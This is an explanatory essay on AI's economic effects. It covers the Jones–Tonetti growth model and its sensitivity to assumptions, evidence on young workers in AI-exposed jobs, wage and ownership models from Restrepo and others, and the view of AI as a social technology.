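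No official statistics record which tasks firms had automated by 1960, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how automation had progressed. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle perform and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. They then averaged the answers. For American private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. These estimates imply that machines took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

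Total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital don't explain, grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. The productivity of labour, as the model defines it, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation raises labour productivity by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, and at σ = 0.3 it should have contributed 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. That leaves roughly −0.1 points for everything else, including people getting better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. They find this plausible, since a graduate inverting a matrix without a computer today would probably be no faster than one in 1950.

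They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving. In the model, 87% of later productivity growth disappears. The tasks that machines already did become so cheap that they make up very little of total costs, and the slower work left to humans limits growth. Freezing automation in 1987 removes at least half of later productivity growth in car making, retail and software, but only 20% in computer manufacturing, where productivity grew quickly for other reasons too.

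The 87% figure is much less reliable than it looks. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the main historical finding would mostly disappear. Individual answers can be checked, such as ChatGPT's answer about car painting in 1957, but there is no independent data series for the whole economy. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the "key 'weak link'" in their results.

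The result also depends on the choice of σ. Freezing automation would have removed 57% of productivity growth at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, and the second figure would mean that productivity fell after 1950. The task lists also include only work that already existed at the start of the period, so they leave out jobs such as repairing computers. And the calculation assumes that engineers would have kept improving machines at the same pace even though firms could not use those machines for new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti admit is unlikely. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because better machines on a fixed list of tasks could not have sustained growth for seventy years.

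### Two simulations of the next fifty years

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They call this loop a flywheel, and it makes growth accelerate in both of their simulations.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2%.

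In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. No economy can have infinite income, so the equations stop describing anything real at that point. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, twice the American trend, so it is better read as an upper extreme than as a forecast.

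Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the flywheel, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ. If Φ is above one, each round of ideas leads to a proportionally bigger next round and growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at a steady rate. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

In the model, people improve by about 0.5% a year and total output initially grows at 3%. Φ is therefore about 1 with an automation rate of 1.7%, and about 2 with the computer industry's rate of 4%. The full calibration of the slow scenario gives 0.95, just below the threshold for an eventual explosion. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti had used σ = 0.5 and put Φ at 1.40, well above the threshold. The model's long-run result thus changed from an eventual explosion to none in just under three months. The forecast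 for 2060 changed much less, from a gain of 19% to one of 13%, so the model is a more reliable guide to the next few decades than to the next few centuries.

The estimates have changed since March, but growth in the slow scenario is still slow. Jones's slides from May 2026 give slightly higher growth in that scenario and noticeably higher growth in the fast one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, puts the fast scenario at 13% growth by 2040 and reports that σ has fallen to 0.2.

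### Why other estimates differ so much

Economists who look only ten years ahead avoid most of this modeling but still disagree widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points, as Jones and Tonetti report. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher by Aghion and Bunel's. The slow simulation's gain of 13% over forty years averages 0.3 points a year, which is between the two estimates.

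Estimates of this kind depend on how much of the economy's work AI takes on within ten years and how much it saves on that work. If AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.75% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If it cuts costs by 20% on tasks that make up 35% of the economy, productivity rises by 7%, or about 0.7 points a year. Neither pair of assumptions is absurd, and surveys of firms should show within a few years which is closer to the truth.

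Calculations like these treat AI as a cheaper way of doing existing work. Explosive growth requires AI to speed up research as well. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, examines this possibility. It is one of several works that Jones and Tonetti cite on explosive growth from automating the production of goods and ideas. Growth can explode even when there are bottlenecks. In the fast simulation, σ is 0.3 throughout, but growth still explodes because the feedback loop is strong enough to automate the bottlenecks away.

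The crucial assumption is how quickly ideas get harder to find. From past data, Jones and Tonetti infer that research spending has to grow by 3% to make the stock of ideas grow by 1%. If that also holds for research done by AI, and some of that research still needs people, the feedback from better AI to faster research will build slowly. If AI systems can improve AI more easily than researchers have made progress in other fields, that feedback can accelerate even while the rest of the economy changes little. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the Jones–Tonetti model can't represent this difference because it combines ideas about AI with all other ideas in a single stock.

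Economists can answer that AI research has its own weak links. In a 2025 paper on AI in research and development, Benjamin Jones suggests that bottlenecks may limit the effect on growth even when AI automates research. A system might design a thousand promising experiments a day, but computers or laboratories would still need time to run them. The long history of American productivity offers little evidence on how much this slows AI research in particular.

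### Will human work remain the bottleneck?

One argument against slow growth is that researchers can target bottlenecks. In the Jones–Tonetti model, a new idea improves machines on every task by the same proportion. Coey expects companies to concentrate instead on the tasks that hold them back, where improvements are worth most. Companies surely have that incentive, but it isn't new. Factory owners always wanted to replace their most expensive labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, they replaced it first. By their measure, this effort automated only about 2% of the remaining human tasks a year. AI would change the forecast only if it made this targeted research succeed more often.

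Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside people and machines. The number of human workers grows slowly, while a company can run more copies of an AI agent as fast as it can buy computing power. If an agent could do a person's whole job, the slow growth of the human workforce would no longer limit how much of that job gets done. But the model already allows machines to take over people's tasks and firms to accumulate machines, so digital workers would change its results mainly if they could do tasks that machines have so far been unable to do. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to need people for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom, none of which an AI agent without a body can do.

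The blog Bayesian Investor agrees that this is the crux and predicts that by about 2030 robots will outperform people at whichever of those tasks growth requires. If so, it expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that robots' software can already learn about as well as people can and mostly needs more data and computing power, so the main remaining obstacle is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

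The point about the data is good, but the 2030 date has much less support. Bayesian Investor relies heavily on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks. The blog says this trend will extend from cognitive to physical work, citing a few examples of dexterous robots. A robot that performs well in a demonstration still has to be cheap, durable and safe around confused patients.

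The formula works the same way whether the scarce task is nursing or generating electricity, so Bayesian Investor isn't quite right to argue that σ stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human. But robots could build power stations much faster than a country can raise and train people, so a shortage of electricity might ease sooner than a shortage of nurses. The supply of land and minerals would be harder to expand, and Conversable Economist cites both as a reason to doubt that AI could ever make everything nearly free.

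Another objection is that the numbers Jones and Tonetti take from the past may not hold in the future. Coey suggests that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The model is very sensitive to this rate. If a 1% increase in ideas required 2% more research spending instead of 3%, and nothing else changed, Φ in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Coey grants that the evidence for such a change is still anecdotal.

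Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines replace people on a task and never assist them. In their model, a better computer helps a worker only by making other tasks cheaper. Coey notes that people often use AI to help with tasks they still do themselves. An electrician who photographs old wiring and gets an instant diagnosis may finish two houses in the time one used to take. If this is common, human work on the bottlenecks will improve faster than 0.5% a year, and growth could pick up without anyone automating the last tasks.

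The strongest reply to all of these objections is still the historical record. Earlier inventions, such as better instruments and computers, also automated parts of research, and growth stayed at 2%. Critics who think AI is different have so far mostly suggested parts of a rival model, and Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. But the record contains no technology that could learn most cognitive jobs, so it can't rule out a break from that trend. Jones doesn't treat it as ruling one out, and in his May slides he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

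### What the productivity figures show

For several years, economists found that AI helped particular workers with particular jobs but saw no effect in national productivity figures. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a review that Imas updates as evidence comes in, originally reported the same gap. He changed that assessment in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the aggregate data. He thinks the revised data show signs of gains from AI.

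This is suggestive, but it isn't yet enough to show which forecast is right. Statisticians can later reverse an upward revision, and productivity also moves with the business cycle. Building data centres adds to national output before anyone uses them. An effect of the size Acemoglu forecasts would be almost impossible to see among these other changes, while one of 0.7 points a year should become visible if it lasted for most of a decade. If AI did lift national productivity, a minority of firms probably produced most of the gain, since fewer than half of the companies in McKinsey's survey reported any effect on their profits.

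Measures of economic output may also leave out some of AI's most valuable effects. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI helped researchers prevent cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, several extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any change in economic growth.

Better data over the next ten or twenty years would help to settle whether the slow or the fast scenario is closer to the truth, but in the slow one it would not show where the economy was heading. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow scenario with three assumptions about the last tasks: that machines eventually do all of them, that people always keep about 3%, and that the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Income per person is indistinguishable across the three cases for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second. If machines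 do everything, their owners eventually receive all income, but if people keep even a few essential tasks, nearly all of it goes to workers.

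## What happens to wages and ownership if machines can do most work?

Workers' income depends heavily on the last few tasks that machines can't do, because those tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. An imaginary town that makes a single product can illustrate this.

### How automation can raise wages and then cut them

Suppose a town of 100 workers makes only chairs. Each chair takes ten hours of work, one hour on each of ten tasks such as sawing, sanding and upholstering, and anyone can do any task. The town also has 9,900 machines that could each work as fast as a person, but at first nobody knows how to program them. Together the workers make 10 chairs an hour, so each earns a tenth of a chair per hour.

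Engineers then automate the tasks one by one. With five tasks automated, a chair takes five hours of human work, and output doubles. Most machines are still idle, so their owners can charge almost nothing for them, and the workers get the whole gain. With nine tasks automated, each worker earns a full chair per hour. Once the tenth task is automated, the machines can make chairs without people, and all 9,900 are put to use. An hour's work is now worth a tenth of a chair, whether a person or a machine does it.

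| Tasks automated | Chairs per hour | Hourly wage, in chairs | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 9 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

Each step of automation has two opposing effects on wages. Displacement pushes wages down, because people who lose a task to machines crowd into the tasks that remain. Higher productivity pushes wages up, because cheaper production raises demand for the work that people still do. In the town, wages rise for nine steps in a row because the productivity effect is larger, then fall sharply when displacement outweighs it.

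Real wages could fall much sooner. If the sawyers can't learn upholstery, automating sawing doesn't raise output, because each of the other tasks still has only ten people. The sawyers also have to compete with idle machines. Wages can also fall if a machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, since the worker loses the task and chairs hardly get cheaper.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "reinstatement" for the opposite of displacement, when new tasks appear that need people. If every buyer in the town began to insist on a chair fitted to their own back, and only people could do the fitting, each chair would again need an hour of human work and wages would recover. The recovery would last until machines learned to fit chairs, so reinstatement protects wages only if new human tasks keep appearing as fast as engineers automate the old ones.

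### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of displacement so far is about people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

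Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks outright instead of to help with them. Base pay barely changed, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

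Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the gap, and they tested several other explanations. Excluding technology firms or accounting for rising interest rates made little difference. The pandemic matters more, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and their relative position among young workers has since dropped by about 30 percentage points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) shows that part of the decline began too early for ChatGPT to explain it.

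Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, could have hurt young graduates. But AI itself could also be hurting graduates more, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

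The most serious doubt is whether the ADP firms, which tend to be large, represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, which is national, and the margin of error for the survey figure included zero. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. This is compatible with the ADP finding, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop has a job, but not in the exposed occupation.

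Results from other countries conflict too. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). Total employment in those occupations rose slightly. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) contrasts this with an analysis of all 27 EU member states by the EU agency Eurofound. In that analysis, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell proportionally slightly more, from 10.2% to 8.9%.

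HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that youth hiring in Canada fell less in the jobs most open to replacement by AI (from 3.2% to 3%) than in jobs with low exposure (from 4% to 3.3%). If AI were displacing young workers, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) attributes conflicts between studies to differences in data, outcomes and measures of exposure. Age bands probably matter too, because a loss among 22-year-olds is easy to miss in a group aged 15 to 29.

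Employers rarely blame AI for job cuts. In an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers, described in Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, 11% of those using AI had reduced their staff in the past year. Of those that had, 9% said AI was the main reason, or about 1% of all employers using AI. Freelancers may be more exposed, since their clients can quickly switch to a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on one online platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, though other research found that freelance demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

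Firms in some occupations exposed to AI have clearly cut back on hiring beginners, and AI is a plausible cause, but this is not a general fall in demand for labour. Healthy employment in 2026 also doesn't show that wages are safe in the long run, since workers in the chair town were best off just before they lost nearly everything.

### Checking as the last scarce task

A drop in entry-level hiring could do harm even if total employment doesn't fall. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, warned that young people who can't find jobs gain no work experience, so Europe could end up with unemployment and a shortage of skilled workers at the same time.

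Catalini, Hui and Wu make this shortage central to their theory in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They expect AI to keep getting cheaper to use as the price of computing falls, while the cost of checking its work falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 contracts a day and one lawyer can properly check ten. The firm can hire a hundred lawyers, sell only the ten checked contracts, or sell all 1,000, including 990 that nobody has read. Competition favours the last option because the firm keeps the revenue while much of the losses from hidden errors falls on other people.

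If checking limits production, people who can check results or accept legal responsibility for them will earn more. Pay for work that is difficult but easy to measure would fall towards the cost of computing, even if the work once required years of training. Jones makes a similar point about directing work, since computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

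Catalini and his co-authors don't think this arrangement is stable. Lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones, so a firm that automates the drafting stops training the people who would later check its contracts. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Each correction a senior lawyer makes can also become training data for the system that replaces her.

The theory depends on AI being bad at checking AI's work. Catalini and his co-authors argue that different systems share blind spots, so a second model may approve the first one's mistakes. This is convincing for decisions whose results take years to appear, such as a pension fund's investments. It is weaker for software, where automatic tests can catch many errors without a second model. If machines do learn to check well, people could lose that work too.

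Much of the income from accepting responsibility for an AI system's output would go to insurers and their shareholders rather than workers, because whoever guarantees the output needs enough money to pay when it fails. Even well-paid checkers might not have much power. A lawyer who holds up 990 contracts a day is expensive to keep, and her employer decides whether she can continue to withhold approval.

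### When computing power sets the wage

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens once machines can do every task that people can. He is an economist at Yale and has sat on an advisory council for Anthropic since May 2025. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work done by computer-controlled machinery. He assumes that the total amount of computing grows without limit.

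He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include live performance, hospitality or crafts, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. In his model all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If only people did some of it, the fixed number of workers would limit growth while more and more computing went to other tasks. A firm could then gain by using some of that computing to do the bottleneck work still done by people.

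After that, a worker in bottleneck work is worth the computing that she saves:

wage = A × c

Here A is the output that one more unit of computing can produce, and c is the computing needed to replicate the most computationally demanding work the worker can do. The wage stays above zero because computing is scarce, and a chip that does her job can't do something else at the same time.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Suppose a chip that performs 10¹⁵ rents for $2 an hour. If doing someone's work takes as much computing as her brain does, it would take 10 to 1,000 chips, and her wage would settle between $20 and $2,000 an hour. But a job may need far less computing than a brain. If better software could do hers with 10¹⁴ operations per second, a tenth of a chip would be enough, and her wage would settle at 20 cents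 an hour.

In that case, firms paying $30 an hour for workers they could replace for 20 cents would bid the rent on chips above $2, and it would keep rising until supply caught up. In the model, the rent eventually settles at A, because once everything is automated, each extra chip adds as much output as the one before.

Labour's share of income falls to zero even if wages never drop. Total output in the simplest case is

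Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the computing done by machines and H is the computing that it would take to replace all workers. Labour's share is therefore H ÷ (Q + H). Suppose Q and H start out equal, so that workers receive half of all income. If Q doubles every year and H stays the same, workers receive about 0.1% of income ten years later. Each of them earns exactly what she did before, but the economy has grown about 500-fold and the owners of computing have received all of the increase.

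The starting point in this example may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, which by his estimates matches the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Replacing eight billion brains would take about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations per second. His argument that labour's share of income would eventually collapse relies on an estimate that capacity could reach 10⁵⁴.

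Whether wages drop suddenly depends on what is holding automation back. In the chair town it was software, and wages crashed because thousands of machines were ready when the last program arrived. If chips are scarce instead, firms automate a worker's last task only once her wage has risen to the cost of the computing needed to do it. Her pay then levels off near that cost instead of crashing, although it may dip earlier as she loses other tasks.

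In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give reasons to expect scarce computing to matter for a long time. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year around 2000 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that human labour would stay cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

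Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than in an economy with no automation. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce as before and earn their old wages. He grants that this might fail if the zone had to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. Thompson and his co-authors object that people already work with a great deal of automation, so an economy without any is the wrong comparison.

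In the chair town, the final wage of 0.1 chairs is no lower than the original one, as Restrepo's result requires, but it is 90% below what workers earned when machines did nine of the ten tasks. The workers cannot go back to that arrangement because they would need 900 machines, which now rent for a tenth of a chair an hour each. Rent would take 90 of the 100 chairs they made each hour.

People may also prefer to be served by people. Thompson and his co-authors give the example of sport, where spectators care about human effort and struggle, which no amount of computing can supply. Restrepo answers that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human if an AI therapist matched the best in the world, was available at any hour and never tired.

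Many patients probably wouldn't pay for a human if a machine did the job as well, but sports fans might. If people always spent 5% of their income on things that only a human could provide, labour's share of income would never fall below 5%, and wages would grow with the economy. Restrepo's cap on wages applies only to work that some finite amount of computing could replace. So the dispute depends on how much people will pay for a human when an equally good machine is available. Their current spending is a poor guide, because for most services they haven't yet had that choice.

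### Who owns the machines?

A worker in the chair town who owned nine machines would have lost nothing when the last task was automated. She would earn a tenth of a chair an hour from her own work and nine tenths in rent, the same total as before. With the same technology but all 9,900 machines divided equally among the townspeople, everyone would receive ten chairs an hour.

These rules are political choices. Restrepo mentions that a society could fund a universal income through redistribution, or it could make computing publicly owned and share the returns widely, as some countries might share the income from land or natural resources. His model doesn't predict which, if either, a society would adopt.

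Workers might hope to keep some bargaining power for as long as automation needs their savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies when that need ends. It treats AI systems that do people's work as "artificial labour", which investors can own and multiply like any other capital. Breakaway occurs when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour can pay for maintaining the machines and automating more tasks, without any savings from wages.

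For example, suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which ordinary capital earns 30, artificial labour 20 and workers 50. If recipients save 40% of the first two kinds of income and 10% of wages, savings are 20 from capital and artificial labour and 5 from wages. If continued automation costs 23 a year, 3 of that must come from workers' savings. If automation then shifts 15 of income from workers to artificial labour, savings from capital and artificial labour rise to 26, enough to cover the full cost.

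This can happen even if automation makes the economy less productive. If total income in the same example fell to 95, with capital still earning 30% of it (28.5) and artificial labour earning 35, savings from these two incomes would be 25.4, still more than 23. Before breakaway, automation could run short of money if it impoverished workers too quickly, but after breakaway this no longer limits it.

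Breakaway doesn't have to make workers poorer. In the model, adding artificial labour lowers total wages only if it can replace human labour easily enough. If capital earns 30% of income, more artificial labour raises wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labour is below about 3.3. The model allows only elasticities above one, so it excludes cases where human labour is a bottleneck.

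Many jobs can last until machines can do nearly all tasks. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job still needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If each job has ten core tasks drawn at random, about 65% of jobs still need someone when machines can do 90% of all tasks. At 99%, only about 10% do. Average income per remaining job could stay high or even rise while total labour income collapses. This average would be a misleading measure of how workers were doing, because pay per unit of labour would still fall towards zero if as many people wanted work as before.

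Edhan and Hellman don't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway. They classify savings by the kind of income they come from, but leave open who receives that income. A country could therefore reach breakaway at the same time whether its citizens held equal shares in every machine or a single family owned them all. The model includes investors' choices about how to finance automation, but not voting, strikes or changes to tax law.

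Restrepo's wage formula could also fail for political reasons, because it assumes competitive markets that pay everyone what they add to output. Thompson and his co-authors warn that great inequality between workers and the owners of AI could give those owners overwhelming political power, which they could use to change how income is divided. Public ownership of computing would then be hardest to achieve when workers most needed it, especially if they had also lost the political influence that comes from doing necessary work.

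In most of these models, work matters only for what it produces or earns, so a person who receives the same income without working is no worse off. Thompson and his co-authors suggest that as people's basic needs are met, they may increasingly want work for its own sake, as a way to create and learn. Full automation would then take away something they value even if income were divided fairly, unless AI could provide equally satisfying activities.

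Restrepo ends by arguing that people would also lose the sense that their work matters to others. They have that sense today because they know the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped. In his AGI economy, hardly anyone would notice if they did. An upholsterer who owned enough machines could still make chairs for pleasure, but nobody in her town would be short of a chair if she stopped.

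## Is AI more like a market or a bureaucracy than like a mind?

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans put today's AI models in the same class as markets and government offices. Their argument appears in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in the journal Science. A town that makes chairs needs a market to set their price and an office to record who owns the workshops. Neither makes chairs, but both shape how strangers deal with one another. Economic models instead treat AI as a new kind of machine or worker.

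A social technology, in this sense, is a systematic way of organising relations among people. The steam engine changed society but doesn't fit this definition. If AI is a social technology, the best guide to its long-run effects is the history of print, markets and bureaucracies, which reshaped societies for centuries even though they have no desires.

### What a job applicant gets from a chatbot

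The first of the argument's three premises is that people supply what the models contain. Developers train the models on text, pictures and video that people have put online, then adjust them to match ratings of their output by tens of thousands of hired workers.

The second is that a model summarises this material. Training keeps statistical patterns, such as which words tend to follow which, and discards most of the rest. The summary is "lossy", meaning nobody could use it to reconstruct all the original documents.

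The third is that other people can use the summary by asking for things in ordinary language. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a blog post about the article, Shalizi adds that a person with the right access to a model could trace and measure how much she drew on particular authors.

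Prices connect strangers in a similar way. When timber runs short, the price of chairs rises, and a buyer can respond sensibly without knowing anything about forests. Farrell and colleagues say that models do for written and visual culture what markets do for the economy.

AI is no less important if it resembles a market or a bureaucracy. Both were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and societies had to invent other institutions to restrain them, including election law and deposit insurance. In his newsletter essay *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell complains that the "normal technology" view, which expects AI to spread over decades, has few specific arguments about such consequences.

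### Who gains when a summary leaves something out?

Farrell and Shalizi extended the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start from the work of Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who helped found AI research. Simon argued that people have too little memory, time and attention to find the best solution to most problems, so they "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough. Institutions help by reducing how much people have to work out for themselves.

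Institutions can do this because they rely on coarse-grainings, which are summaries that keep some information about a situation and discard the rest. Even macaques use them. Members of a troop exchange signals of submission that maintain a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so each animal can decide whether to fight without remembering every past encounter. Human societies need summaries that work among millions of strangers, such as prices, census categories and measures of national income.

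Every such summary has blind spots, and some people may profit from them. Farrell and Shalizi cite an example from *Nature's Metropolis*, William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, the city's grain traders began to sort grain into broad grades so that distant buyers could order by grade without inspecting the load. Farmers sold to the owners of grain elevators, large storehouses that held grain until shipment.

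Suppose inspectors score wheat from 0 to 100 but report only its grade. Wheat that scores 80 or more is Grade 1, and wheat that scores 60 to 79 is Grade 2. Millers value a bushel at one cent per point. A miller who orders Grade 1 can be sure only that it scores at least 80, so he pays 80 cents a bushel. For the same reason, he pays 60 cents for Grade 2. One farmer brings 1,000 bushels that score 90, and another brings 1,000 that score 70. The elevator owner buys both loads and mixes them.

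| | First farmer | Second farmer | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Score | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Grade | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Value at the grade price | $800 | $600 | $1,600 |
| Value at one cent per point | $900 | $700 | $1,600 |

The owner pays $1,400 and sells the mixture for $1,600. His $200 profit is what the two farmers lost because the grades didn't count their extra ten points. The miller gets what he paid for, and the owner hasn't lied. With grades ten points wide, both farmers would have received full payment, but inspectors would have had more work.

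The real farmers felt robbed but struggled to organise against a grading system that looked merely technical. The conflict was over how to divide the gains, and the farmers might not have wanted to abolish the system, since it also made it possible to sell grain across the country.

People who lose out because of an AI model's summary could find it even harder to complain. A farmer could at least learn that the cutoff was 80. Farrell and Shalizi point out that the distinctions inside a language model may not match any human concept, so someone whose application is ranked low by the model may be unable to say what the model overlooked.

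### Could AI run a government department?

Bureaucracies exist partly because no single official can know or decide enough. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could ease this limit, and they describe two designs. In the first, a single vast system copies itself as needed, and the copies share what they learn. In the second, AI agents fill the posts of an ordinary hierarchy. To prepare a recommendation on licensing, for example, one agent could read the regulations while another checked the case law and a third contacted outside parties. A human administrator would then approve or reject the recommendation.

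Such a system would work faster than people and, they argue, more predictably and with less emotion. Better summaries could also be fairer. America's tax authority uses simple software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are easy to check by fixed rules. As a result, audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances and also check the complicated returns of the rich.

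Part of this case follows from the definition of AGI, since a system that matches or beats people at every kind of decision will make good administrative decisions. Farrell and Shalizi object that many decisions have no best answer. Their example, taken from Simon, is the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s that had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and spending in ways that would revive the economy.

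Imagine that such an agency can afford one of two plans. The first helps 1,000 families this winter and creates 200 lasting jobs, and the second helps 600 families and creates 500 jobs. If a lasting job counts the same as helping one family, the first plan wins by 1,200 to 1,100. If a job counts double, the second wins by 1,600 to 1,400. A computer can work out that the answer changes when a job counts as much as helping one and a third families, but not how much a job ought to count, because that isn't a fact about the economy.

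People can settle such questions only by bargaining. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) describes how Americans designed an algorithm to allocate kidneys for transplant. Doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families disagreed about what would be fair, and took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept.

This reply is a strong objection to the hope for a neutral machine that administers everything optimally, but a weaker one to the prediction that governments will need far fewer officials. Human officials have no common scale for these goals either, and an AI system could presumably muddle through as they do. Farrell and Shalizi answer that goals conflict at every level of an agency, where officials keep adjusting to one another. If AI took over those levels, somebody would still be deciding how much each goal counts, perhaps a few people at the top who wrote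 the system's instructions. Bullock and his co-authors also worry about such centralised control, which they consider perhaps the most important danger and incompatible with a free society.

They also warn about perfect enforcement. In 2022 American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police usually ignore it. Many laws depend on officials' discretion, and a system that detected every breach would make those laws much harsher.

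AI could still improve bureaucracies a good deal. The branches of the US armed forces use such different vocabularies that the Defense Department has a programme to standardise them, and language models could help because they translate jargon well. They could also connect papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida that nobody had thought to compare. But some differences in wording reflect differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation could hide these until an operation went wrong.

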